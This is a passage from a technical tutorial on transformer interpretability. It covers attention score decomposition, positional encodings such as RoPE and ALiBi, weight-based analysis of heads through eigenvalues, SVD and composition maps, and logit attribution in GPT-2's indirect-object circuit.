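to the score, before the division by √d_head. To choose which heads to explain, they also compute how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head. This quantity multiplies the attention weight by f_t^T W_OV f_s, where s is the source feature and t the target, so unlike a vector's size it takes direction into account.

In the "Aunt Sally" text, this analysis also covers the first half of the induction circuit. The heads that carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally" got their scores mainly from first-name features at "Sally" and features for titles before names at "Aunt". On a heatmap, these heads would look like plain previous-token heads. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", a match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary" contributed to the later heads' scores, and so did a separate match between features for names of aunts and uncles.

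Sometimes the attention weight is itself the result of a computation. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered yes, and some heads attended from the colour to "banana" because the two fit together. Other heads did so when the question said red, because the two did not fit. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups reversed their attention and changed the answer to no. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. A heatmap of these heads is informative only to someone who already knows what they compute.

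The method leaves several things out. Kamath and colleagues did not study how position affects the scores, though an induction head should presumably prefer the most recent match. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but they could not see how the model had worked out which option was correct, because their features do not capture everything in the stream. They also expect heads to have further roles on other texts, which a study of single prompts would miss. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last gap with an interactive tool for studying heads, modelled on displays of how features behave across a whole dataset.

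Other work breaks attention scores into parts differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features without first training an autoencoder. Bushnaq and colleagues split W_QK into pairs of pieces, so the parts don't depend on a particular text. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates each query and each key into an average and a specific part, which gives four terms. Two of these terms contain the average key. Unless a position encoding makes them vary between sources, they are the same for every source, and softmax cancels them however large they are.

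A large term in a score therefore need not explain any attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to account for this by applying softmax to the scores between features. But that makes all the features in the dictionary compete with one another, whereas in a real text only the positions in that text compete.

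## How does a head know where tokens are?

The score x_i^T W_QK x_j depends only on the residual stream vectors of the two tokens. If those vectors held only token embeddings, a head would give an earlier "not" the same score whether it was one token back or a thousand. The induction circuit needs a head that attends to the previous token, so models have to add position information somewhere, and they differ in where they add it.

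### A vector for each position

GPT-2 adds a learned vector p_i to the token embedding e_i = W_E t_i. A first-layer score then has four terms:

(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j) = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

| Term | Depends on | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e_i^T W_QK e_j | both tokens | make "K" attend to "Israel" anywhere |
| e_i^T W_QK p_j | present token, source position | make a full stop attend to the start of the text |
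| p_i^T W_QK e_j | present position, source token | make late positions attend to line breaks |
| p_i^T W_QK p_j | both positions | make every token attend to the one before it |

The original transformer used fixed sinusoids, with a pair of coordinates (cos ωi, sin ωi) at position i for each of several frequencies ω. Moving one token along rotates each pair by its own ω. Elhage and colleagues point out that W_QK can therefore make a head attend to any relative position by including the right rotation. For one pair, the position-position term can be proportional to cos(ω(i − j − 1)), which is largest at the previous token, j = i − 1.

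Once the position embedding p_i is added to the residual stream, it follows the same paths as the token embedding. Heads move W_OV p_j along with the token's information, and the direct path adds W_U p_i to the logits regardless of the text. Elhage and colleagues avoid this in their own models by adding sinusoidal position embeddings only when computing queries and keys. The attention scores in these models still have all four content and position terms.

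### Distance penalties, or nothing

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty m(i − j) from the score, where i − j is the distance back to the source token and m is a fixed slope for each head. W_QK remains a single matrix, and each extra token of distance multiplies a source's relative weight by e^(−m). This makes a head favour nearby text, but the penalty can't produce a previous-token head by itself, because it is always smaller for the current token than for the previous one.

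Some models have no position encoding. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single head in such a model can't reliably attend to the previous token. If a start marker is followed by the same token twice, the two copies have the same key, so they get equal attention weights of at most one half each. The proof covers a head that reads token embeddings directly, but a later head could use position information that earlier heads have computed.

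The causal mask gives a model information about position even without a positional encoding. A head that attends equally to every available position gives the start marker a weight of 1/i at position i, so its output varies with position. Neighbouring positions also average nearly the same tokens, which makes their vectors similar. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes this similarity as the main signal and reports that small models trained to predict position could use it. But *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the mask doesn't replace an encoding. When the training data favoured particular positions, models without an encoding learned only a preference for the beginning of the sequence, while models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings also learned one for the end.

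### Rotary encoding: one QK matrix per distance

Most current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair k at position i by the angle i·g_k, where

g_k = b^(−2(k−1)/d_head)

and the base b was originally 10,000. The fastest pair turns one radian per token and comes full circle in about 6.3 tokens. With a head size of 128, the slowest pair needs more than 50,000.

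Write Rot(i) for all the rotations at position i. In the dot product, only the difference between the two positions survives:

(Rot(i) W_Q x_i)^T (Rot(j) W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R_δ W_K x_j

Here δ = i − j is the distance, and R_δ = Rot(i)^T Rot(j) rotates each pair of coordinates back by δ·g_k. Each relative position has its own interaction matrix, W_Q^T R_δ W_K (*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, 2025). The W_QK of earlier sections is this matrix at δ = 0, so it describes only how a position attends to itself. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the head has 2,048 such matrices, each with its own table of token-to-token scores.

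The matrices are closely related, though. For a given query and key, each pair of coordinates adds

a cos(g_k δ) + b sin(g_k δ), with a = q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2 and b = q_1 k_2 − q_2 k_1

Here, b is a coefficient, not the base. The content of the two tokens determines the height and starting point of a wave, and the distance between them determines the position along it.

### A previous-token head from one rotation

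Let the stream have two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for every token, and the second says which token it is. The head has one pair of coordinates, which turns one radian per token, and these weights:

W_Q = c [1 0; 0 0]  and  W_K = c [cos 1 0; sin 1 0]

Both matrices ignore the second coordinate, so all queries are the same and all keys are the same, with each key one radian ahead of the query. The QK matrix for distance δ is

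W_Q^T R_δ W_K = c² [cos(δ − 1) 0; 0 0]

Choose c so that the score, after division by √d_head, is 10 cos(δ − 1):

| Tokens back | Score | Weight at the 6th token | Weight at the 8th token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.4 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.980 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −9.9 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 5 | −6.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 2.8 | – | 0.000 |
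| 7 | 9.6 | – | 0.397 |

The head works well at the sixth token. At the eighth, the rotation has almost come full circle, so the token seven back scores nearly as high as the previous one. A second pair helps because it comes full circle at a different distance. In a head of size 128, the second-fastest pair turns 0.866 radians per token. If half the score comes from that pair, then at the eighth token the previous token gets 0.92 of the attention and the token seven back gets 0.05.

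Barbero and colleagues prove that heads of this kind can attend as sharply as desired in a text of any fixed length, if the query and key vectors are long enough. They also found previous-token heads in Google's Gemma 7B that use nearly the same construction. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) explains that real queries and keys can be nearly constant because token embeddings lie roughly on a cone and so share a large common component, like the 1 in the example. The fast and medium rotations then reinforce one another at a particular distance.

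The example also conflicts with a common explanation of RoPE, that it makes attention fade with distance. Attention does fade when queries and keys start out aligned. But Barbero and colleagues show that for any nonzero query and any distance, there is a key whose score with that query is highest at exactly that distance. For random Gaussian queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

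### Fast and slow rotations in trained models

Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each coordinate pair in Gemma 7B's queries and keys to see which rotations the model uses. A pair's length limits how much it can add to a score. The slow pairs were much longer in every layer. Fast pairs mattered mostly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for using them, one of which attends to the current token and the other to the previous one. Llama 3.1 8B also used slow pairs more. Barbero and colleagues suspect that slow pairs carry meaning, because the distance between tokens hardly affects how well they match.

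*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines a head as acting positionally if shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. It proves that a head can do both only if it attends uniformly. In Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3 models, slow rotations were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately fast ones with positional behaviour. The fastest were associated with nearly uniform attention, which fits poorly with the Gemma 7B heads above. In small one-head models, restricting which frequencies the head could use controlled whether it could do positional or symbolic tasks.

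Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object that a slow rotation still encodes position, only over longer distances. A pair that turns g radians per token can order distances unambiguously up to half a turn, or π/g tokens. They prove that if the relevant information lies within W tokens, the most useful frequency by their measure is π/W. To test this, they trained small attention-only models on noisy sequences in which an underlying value stayed constant for blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The task was always to retrieve the token 16 back, but the average frequency the models used fell as the blocks got longer, at about 3.02/B for blocks of B tokens. Larger models trained on longer maths problems also shifted to slower rotations.

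I think Wu and colleagues are right that "slow" doesn't mean "free of position", but their experiments don't show whether a given slow pair in a language model is used to compare meanings, to find distant text, or both.

 The most direct evidence comes from Barbero and colleagues, who trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with some pairs left unrotated. The table gives their perplexity:

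| Rotation | Wiki | FlanV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Only the fastest quarter of pairs | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |

Those models evidently didn't need their slowest pairs to encode position, at least with a context of 8,000 tokens. The gain from leaving those pairs unrotated is too small to show much more, since leaving the fastest quarter unrotated also beat full rotation on one of the two datasets.

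The slow pairs matter more when a model has to handle texts longer than those it trained on. One remedy, position interpolation, divides every angle by the same factor. In the worked example, halving the angle changes the score to 10 cos(δ/2 − 1), which peaks two tokens back, so the previous-token head stops working. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect in a small model that had learned to attend a fixed distance back. Halving the angles moved its attention towards the middle of a text twice as long. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) explain in *RoVE* that YaRN, a widely used alternative, slows the slow rotations and leaves the fastest unchanged.

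Training can also set the frequencies. *LeRoPE* (2026) learns one number per frequency, 32 in all, and did better than fixed frequencies in models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, ordinary RoPE needed 3.4% more compute to match it. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for separate frequencies in each head, because the useful ones depend on how wide a stretch of text the head covers.

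### Rotating only part of a head

If a head rotates only some of its coordinates, its QK matrices split exactly into a fixed part and a part that depends on distance. With c for the unrotated rows of W_Q and W_K and r for the rotated ones,

W_Q^T R_δ W_K = W_Q,c^T W_K,c + W_Q,r^T R_δ W_K,r

Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, report that Pythia and Qwen3-Next rotate a quarter of the coordinates, GLM-4.5 rotates half, and the Llama series and most Qwen models rotate all of them. They also trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, varying the fraction rotated. Rotating about 10% gave nearly the same final loss as rotating everything, though the 10% model did slightly worse at a context of 8,192 tokens. Models with no rotation ended with a higher loss, and in two settings their training broke down until the researchers normalized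 the queries and keys.

Other models leave rotation out of whole layers. Urrutia and colleagues describe a design that improved question answering by alternating layers with and without rotation. In a layer without rotation, each head again has a single QK matrix for all distances.

### Pointer arithmetic

Position vectors in the stream also allow the Q-composition version of induction, in which an early head g copies the position of the earlier "A" for a later head h to use. In the text used before, a start marker followed by A B C A, head g adds W_OV^g p_2 to the stream at position 5. The later head's score for source j then includes

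(W_OV^g p_2)^T W_QK^h p_j

If the matrices between the two position vectors shift the address forward by one, this term is largest at j = 3, the position of "B". The token at position 5 also matches itself, so the position-position term of head g has to reduce attention to the current position.

This route needs no previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues call such methods pointer arithmetic, because position vectors act like the addresses of tokens. The route requires W_V to read p_2, so it isn't available when position affects only the attention scores, as in RoPE, ALiBi and the models of Elhage and colleagues.

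Some information about absolute position gets into rotary models. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace it to two causes. First, the causal mask gives later positions more sources to attend to, which changes the total that softmax divides by. Second, heads that use the first position as an attention sink read a stream vector that depends only on the token there. Replacing the start marker's embedding removed 40% of the second effect at early positions. Pointer arithmetic requires a separate address for every position, which a trace of the first token doesn't provide.

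### Values that depend on distance

RoPE changes where a head attends but not what it moves. RoVE, the method that García-Castellanos and colleagues propose, also rotates each value by its position and rotates the averaged result back by the position of the destination. The head's output becomes

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O R_δ W_V x_j

so the OV circuit is also a family of matrices, one per distance. This lets a head subtract at one destination what it adds at another: in a pair that turns one radian per token, a value from three tokens back arrives almost exactly reversed.

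A head is then no longer a single product A ⊗ W_OV. In a one-layer model, its term in the path expansion becomes a sum over distances:

Σ_δ (A ⊙ S_δ) ⊗ (W_U W_O R_δ W_V W_E)

where S_δ is 1 for pairs of positions at distance δ and 0 elsewhere, so it picks out one diagonal of the attention pattern. With the pattern frozen, the result is still linear in the tokens, but the single OV table has become one table per distance.

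García-Castellanos and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 124 and 354 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. In the larger model, RoVE lowered perplexity at that length only from 15.64 to 15.52, but raised the average score on few-shot tasks from 0.166 to 0.186. At 4,096 tokens, with YaRN applied to both, perplexity was 18.4 with RoVE and 48.6 without it. They don't yet know why RoVE helps so much on longer texts. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for a different reason. Its keys also serve as values, so they carry their rotation into the output, and the model has to rotate the output back.

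## What can be read from the weight matrices alone?

A model's weights are the same for every text, unlike its attention patterns. We can therefore sometimes tell from the weights, without running the model, that a head copies what it attends to or that one head can read another's output. The skip-trigram tables of one-layer models were also computed from the weights. Such a table can have 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, so most weight-based methods break each matrix into a small number of directions.

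### Testing whether a head copies

Let M = W_U W_OV W_E be a head's OV circuit, extended to tokens. Column a of M lists how attending to token a changes each logit. If a mixture of tokens v is an eigenvector of M with a positive eigenvalue λ, so that M v = λ v, attending to that mixture raises the same mixture of logits. Eigenvectors usually have entries of both signs, so Elhage and colleagues describe them as two sets of tokens, such as singular and plural words, where each token makes its own set more likely and the other set less likely.

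A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many of them are complex numbers. A head with almost only positive ones is therefore unlikely to be an accident. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, write the test as a single number:

score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and near 0 for a random matrix.

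Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,257 by 50,257 matrix directly would be very slow, but M is the product of a tall matrix P = W_U W_O and a wide matrix Q = W_V W_E. If P Q v = λ v and λ isn't zero, multiplying both sides by Q gives

Q P (Q v) = λ (Q v)

So Q P, which is only 64 by 64, has the same nonzero eigenvalues. The other 50,193 eigenvalues of M are zero.

This is the test by which 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model looked like copiers. The diagonal entries of M, which give each token's effect on its own logit, were also mostly positive. The two measures are related, because the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the problem:

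M = [−1 −6; 1 4]

Suppose a head's OV circuit for a two-token vocabulary is the matrix [[−1, −6], [1, 4]], where each column gives the effect of attending to one token on the two output logits. The diagonal sums to 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and the copying score is 1, the maximum. But the first column is (−1, 1), so attending to the first token lowers that token's logit and raises the other's.

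This can happen because the eigenvectors, (3, −1) for λ = 1 and (2, −1) for λ = 2, are almost parallel. The first token on its own is (1, 0), which is the first eigenvector minus the second. M leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and doubles the second, so the result is (3, −1) − (4, −2) = (−1, 1). Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treat the test as strong evidence of copying rather than proof. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than copying individual tokens.

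### Singular directions

Eigenvectors describe only inputs that come out pointing along the same line. The singular value decomposition lets the input and output directions differ:

W_OV = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + σ_64 u_64 v_64^T

Each term multiplies the source vector's component along v_k by the singular value σ_k and writes the result along u_k. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's.

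The two-token matrix has singular values 7.34 and 0.27, so one term of its singular value decomposition makes up nearly all of the matrix. That term reads from the direction (0.19, 0.98), which is mostly the second token, and writes to (−0.83, 0.56), which lowers the first token and raises the second. The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, don't show this.

For W_QK, each term pairs a direction at the destination with a direction at the source. In an MLP layer, W_in and W_out need separate decompositions because the nonlinear function sits between them. (Bilinear layers, which replace that function with a product, are easier to analyse from weights.)

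To turn a writing direction u_k into words, one computes W_U u_k and looks at the tokens with the highest scores. The lowest scores matter too, since flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the term unchanged. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) did this for the OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 models. The top tokens of many directions shared an obvious theme. When they deleted one direction from the weights, the logits of tokens related to its theme changed much more than those of unrelated tokens.

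The deletion is a weak causal test. A component that writes u_k adds a multiple of W_U u_k to the logits through the direct route, so removing it must affect the tokens at the top of that list. Interpreting the lists also depends on a reader's judgement of what counts as a theme. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two directions gives an equally valid decomposition, so the individual directions are unstable when the values are nearly equal. A singular direction of W_out also corresponds to a particular pattern of activity over all the layer's neurons, which the nonlinear function may never produce.

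Brown compared the method with similar work on image models and reported that the direction with the largest singular value is systematically harder to interpret. In one image model, it tended to represent a fur-like texture common to many classes. Singular values are therefore a poor guide to how interpretable a direction is. Others still use the approach. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads and MLP layers into singular directions to look for separate computations within one component, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes the singular directions of MLP weights as an alternative to training sparse autoencoders.

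### Reading every matrix in vocabulary space

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, went further and tried to read all of a model's weights as relations between words, mostly in GPT-2 medium. Let W_U^+ be a matrix that undoes W_U, so that W_U^+ W_U x = x. Then, ignoring normalization, an attention score in any layer equals

x_i^T W_QK x_j = (W_U x_i)^T [(W_U^+)^T W_QK W_U^+] (W_U x_j)

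The matrix in square brackets has one entry for each pair of vocabulary tokens. Dar and colleagues replaced W_U^+ with W_U^T because a short list of top tokens represented a vector poorly when they used an exact inverse. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the replacement turns the bracket into W_E^T W_QK W_E, the same table as in a one-layer model. The equation is exact before this replacement, but it would also hold if the stream had nothing to do with words, so whether the entries mean anything has to be tested empirically.

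In some of the model's 384 heads, the largest entries linked word parts, places or gendered words, but these examples were picked by hand. The MLP neuron examples were drawn at random, but only from the roughly 5% of neurons whose reading and writing directions shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens.

Their other tests were more systematic:

- On 60 film reviews, the top tokens of the most active weight vectors overlapped more with the top tokens of the stream at that point than with those of a random stream vector. Some overlap is unsurprising for vectors that the layer has just written there.
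- In BERT models trained from different random seeds, weights from a given layer matched the same layer of the other model once both were projected onto the vocabulary.
- They used the shared vocabulary to pass stream vectors from GPT-2 medium into a sentiment classifier built on the smaller GPT-2. In 3 of 11 attempts, accuracy reached about 70%, where guessing gives 50%.
- After they trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the changes in most groups of weights projected to words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The exceptions were W_O and W_out.

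The last result fits the theory poorly, because the case for reading weights in terms of output words is clearest for W_O and W_out, which write to the stream. Together, the tests show that the vocabulary captures something about weights throughout the model, but they don't show that the model works in vocabulary space.

Dar and colleagues also read the individual rows of W_V and columns of W_O, 64 of each per head. Unlike the singular directions of W_OV, these depend on how that matrix is factored into W_O and W_V.

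### Channels of a few dimensions

The composition score averages over all of the heads' directions, so it can miss a link that uses only one of them. Splitting the writing head into singular directions fixes this. For a single term, the K-composition score becomes

‖W_QK u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖_F

In the earlier example of two heads that share a single direction, this is 1/8 for that direction, well above chance, and 0 for the other 63 directions.

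Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied this idea in *Talking Heads* to a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to 26 heads in 2023. Some of these, the inhibition heads, keep later heads from attending to the repeated name. After decomposing the heads, Merullo and colleagues could use the weights alone to predict links between heads several layers apart. They also found that these links used only a few dimensions of the residual stream.

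Merullo and colleagues then tested the channels by intervening on them. In GPT-2, moving the stream vector within one three-dimensional subspace changed which list item the later heads selected. Long lists crowd this small space, which helps explain why the model often recalls the wrong item. Changing the stream or the weights according to this account often improved accuracy on a list-recall task by more than 20%. This is good evidence that the channels carry information, though they knew from earlier experiments which heads to look at.

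### Mapping every connection

Wang's communication map, which covers models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, starts without a known circuit. For a reading matrix R and a writing matrix W, the score C is the composition score, and its square can be written in terms of singular directions:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is the k-th reading direction's share of the sum of R's squared singular values, q_l is the l-th writing direction's share of the same sum for W, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions.

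To judge a score, one needs to know what unrelated components would give. If we rotate one of the two components at random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values. Wang also derives the exact variance, so each pair gets a z-score, its distance from chance in standard deviations. In untrained models, only 2 to 3% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many lie that far below. Training changes this a great deal:

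| GPT-2 small | Far above chance | Far below chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-composition | 61% | 27% |
| K-composition | 55% | 34% |
| V-composition | 25% | 65% |

In the Pythia models, the high scores appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the low scores appeared later. Wang doesn't know why V-composition falls below chance so often.

Random rotation is too weak a test for picking out important links, since nearly half of all pairs in GPT-2 small would pass it. To build the map, Wang therefore compares each pair with other pairs that have the same kind of composition and the same number of layers between them. After a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, 1,051 of 28,512 possible links remain. The comparison assumes that most pairs in each group aren't specially connected, so a link on the map is unusually strong for its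 group.

The map recovers known structure. In GPT-2 small, the strongest K-composition into all five induction heads comes from the same previous-token head. An algorithm that groups densely connected heads also put all five into one community of 30 heads. Wang tested this community by replacing its heads' outputs with their averages. The table compares how much this reduced the model's ability to predict a repeated block of random tokens with the effect of removing two kinds of random sets of 30 heads.

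| Model | Heads in community | Community removed | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

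A value above 100% means the model predicts the repeat worse than the original block. The first two rows are convincing, but in GPT-Neo, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the community. The Pythia-2.8B community contains 43% of all heads, and the random sets drawn from the same layers share half their heads with it, so that result is weak evidence about where copying happens.

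In GPT-2 small, removing only the five induction heads reduced copying ability by 60.8%, and removing only the other 25 heads in their community reduced it by 72.9%. The community on the map therefore includes other heads that copying depends on. Wang knew which heads performed induction before choosing this community, and the functions of the other communities have not been tested.

The map also helped find the two-dimensional plane whose deletion stops copying. Wang added up how strongly all the heads and embedding matrices couple to each direction in the stream, took the top ten directions, and kept the two that carried the most position information relative to token information. In Pythia-160m, deleting this pair destroyed 96% of copying, compared with 46% for deleting the top two directions. Pythia models have no position embeddings to read, so Wang estimated the position information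 by running the model on random tokens, which means that their plane doesn't come from the weights alone.

### Do models use the channels?

A component may never write along some of these channels, whatever the text. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used methods from brain research to compare attention heads' connections in the weights with their activity on text. Their structural measure is the size of the product of two heads' matrices, summed over Q-, K- and V-composition. Their functional measure is how closely the sizes of two heads' outputs rise and fall together across up to 100,000 tokens, after removing the effect of the stream's overall size.

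| Correlation between the two measures | All layers | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

We can learn very little from the weights about which heads are active together. The channels may still be in use, because an earlier head can change where a later head attends, or the direction in which the later head writes, without changing the size of the later head's output. Li and colleagues ran no ablations that could settle whether the channels are used.

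Grouping GPT-2 small's heads by the activity measure alone partly reproduced the seven known roles in the 26-head circuit. Agreement was 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.17 when the role labels were shuffled.

The two maps also treat the size of the weights differently. Wang's score doesn't depend on it, so two heads with tiny weights can have a perfect score even if almost nothing passes between them. Li and colleagues keep it, so heads with large weights dominate. Both maps require first multiplying the learned scales of layer normalization into the reading matrices, as Wang does. Otherwise, the scores describe matrices that the model never applies to the stream. In models with rotary position encoding, there is also the problem that W_QK is the right matrix only at distance zero.

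Even a correct singular value decomposition of the weights ranks directions by how much the matrix would scale inputs of equal size. On a real text, a head's k-th direction contributes σ_k (v_k · x) u_k, where x is the residual stream vector, so its size also depends on x. If x has a component of 0.1 along a direction with singular value 10 and a component of 5 along a direction with singular value 2, the first contributes a vector of length 1 and the second a vector of length 10. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of trained models with those of random matrices and found signs of learning among both the largest and the smallest. The directions at both ends overlapped considerably with the main directions of the model's activations, so keeping only the largest singular values can discard learned information.

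Bhargav and Gu saw a related effect in a three-layer model they trained to continue sequences of vectors. The combined OV matrix of its first layer didn't look like a copying matrix, but when they applied it to real residual stream vectors, the output was close to a multiple of the input. A straight line explained 83% of the variation, compared with 60% for random vectors.

The directions along which the residual stream varies most aren't always the best ones for isolating a behavior. In GPT-2 small, Wang compared the plane chosen from the weights with the two directions of greatest variance on ordinary text. Deleting the plane removed 92% of copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. Deleting the two high-variance directions removed 87% of copying but raised that loss by 7.0 nats.

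## Which component made the model give this answer?

The weights limit what a component can write, but you have to run the model to see what it wrote on a particular text. Because the final stream is a sum, one run is enough to split any logit into a share for each component. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Removing a component often changes the logit by a different amount than its share.

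### Splitting a logit

Let c_1, …, c_n be the vectors that the embeddings, heads and MLP layers write at the last position, and let w_t be the row of W_U for token t. Freeze the scale σ of the final normalization at its recorded value and multiply its other fixed operations into W_U. Apart from a constant,

logit(t) = w_t · (c_1 + … + c_n) / σ = Σ_k w_t · c_k / σ

and the k-th term is the attribution of component k.

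A single logit means little, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Most studies therefore split the difference between the logits of two tokens, a and b:

logit(a) − logit(b) = Σ_k (w_a − w_b) · c_k / σ

This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, take a two-dimensional stream with w_Mary = (2, 1), w_John = (−1, 1) and σ = 1:

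| Component | Vector | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head A | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| MLP | (0.5, 4) | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | (1, 5) | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The MLP added the most to the logit for "Mary", but it raised the logit for "John" nearly as much. Head A did the most to raise "Mary" relative to "John". The total difference of 3 between the two logits makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John". Each component's share depends on which tokens are compared. A component that raises both names equally above all other words gets a share of zero here, even if the model would not have answered with a name without it.

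### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The standard test case is the name task from the previous section, known as indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56.

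To find the heads responsible, they introduced path patching. It pairs each sentence with a copy that has three unrelated names, so that the copy has no right answer:

1. Run the model on both texts and record every head's output.
2. Run it again on the original. Give one head its output from the copy, and hold all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Read the logits from the resulting final stream. The change in the logit difference is the head's effect without any route through other heads.

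To test a link to a later head, one instead takes the later head's queries, keys or values from step 2, inserts them into a fresh run on the original input, and recomputes everything after them. The MLP layers recompute in step 2, so this "direct" effect includes changes that the earlier head's output causes through later MLP layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the difference sharply. These name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference, because these heads attend to the same name and lower its logit. Working backwards from the name movers' queries, and then from the heads that influence those, gave a circuit of 26 heads:

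| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | mark the repeated name and its position |
| Previous-token | word after first "John" | first "John" | supply keys for the induction heads |
| Induction | second "John" | word after first "John" | also mark the repetition |
| Inhibition | last word | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
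| Name movers | last word | "Mary" | raise "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | last word | "Mary" | lower "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | last word | varies | mostly replace missing name movers |

The four inhibition heads largely determine the answer, although none of them has a large direct effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model gave "John" the higher logit.

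The model kept 87% of the logit difference when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output. But a deliberate search found sets of circuit heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than the full model, by up to 3.09 logits, so the full model must have other ways of doing the task.

### Why removing a component gives a different number

The direct effect of a change to one component is the change in the logit when all other components keep their recorded outputs. The total effect is the change in the logit when every later component can respond. If σ stays fixed, the total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect, which is the sum of the changes in the later components' shares. The direct effect of replacing a component's output with zero is therefore minus that component's attribution, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows.

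Suppose an early component has an attribution of 1, and only one later component reads its output:

| What the later component does | Its share before removal | Its share after | Total fall in the logit |
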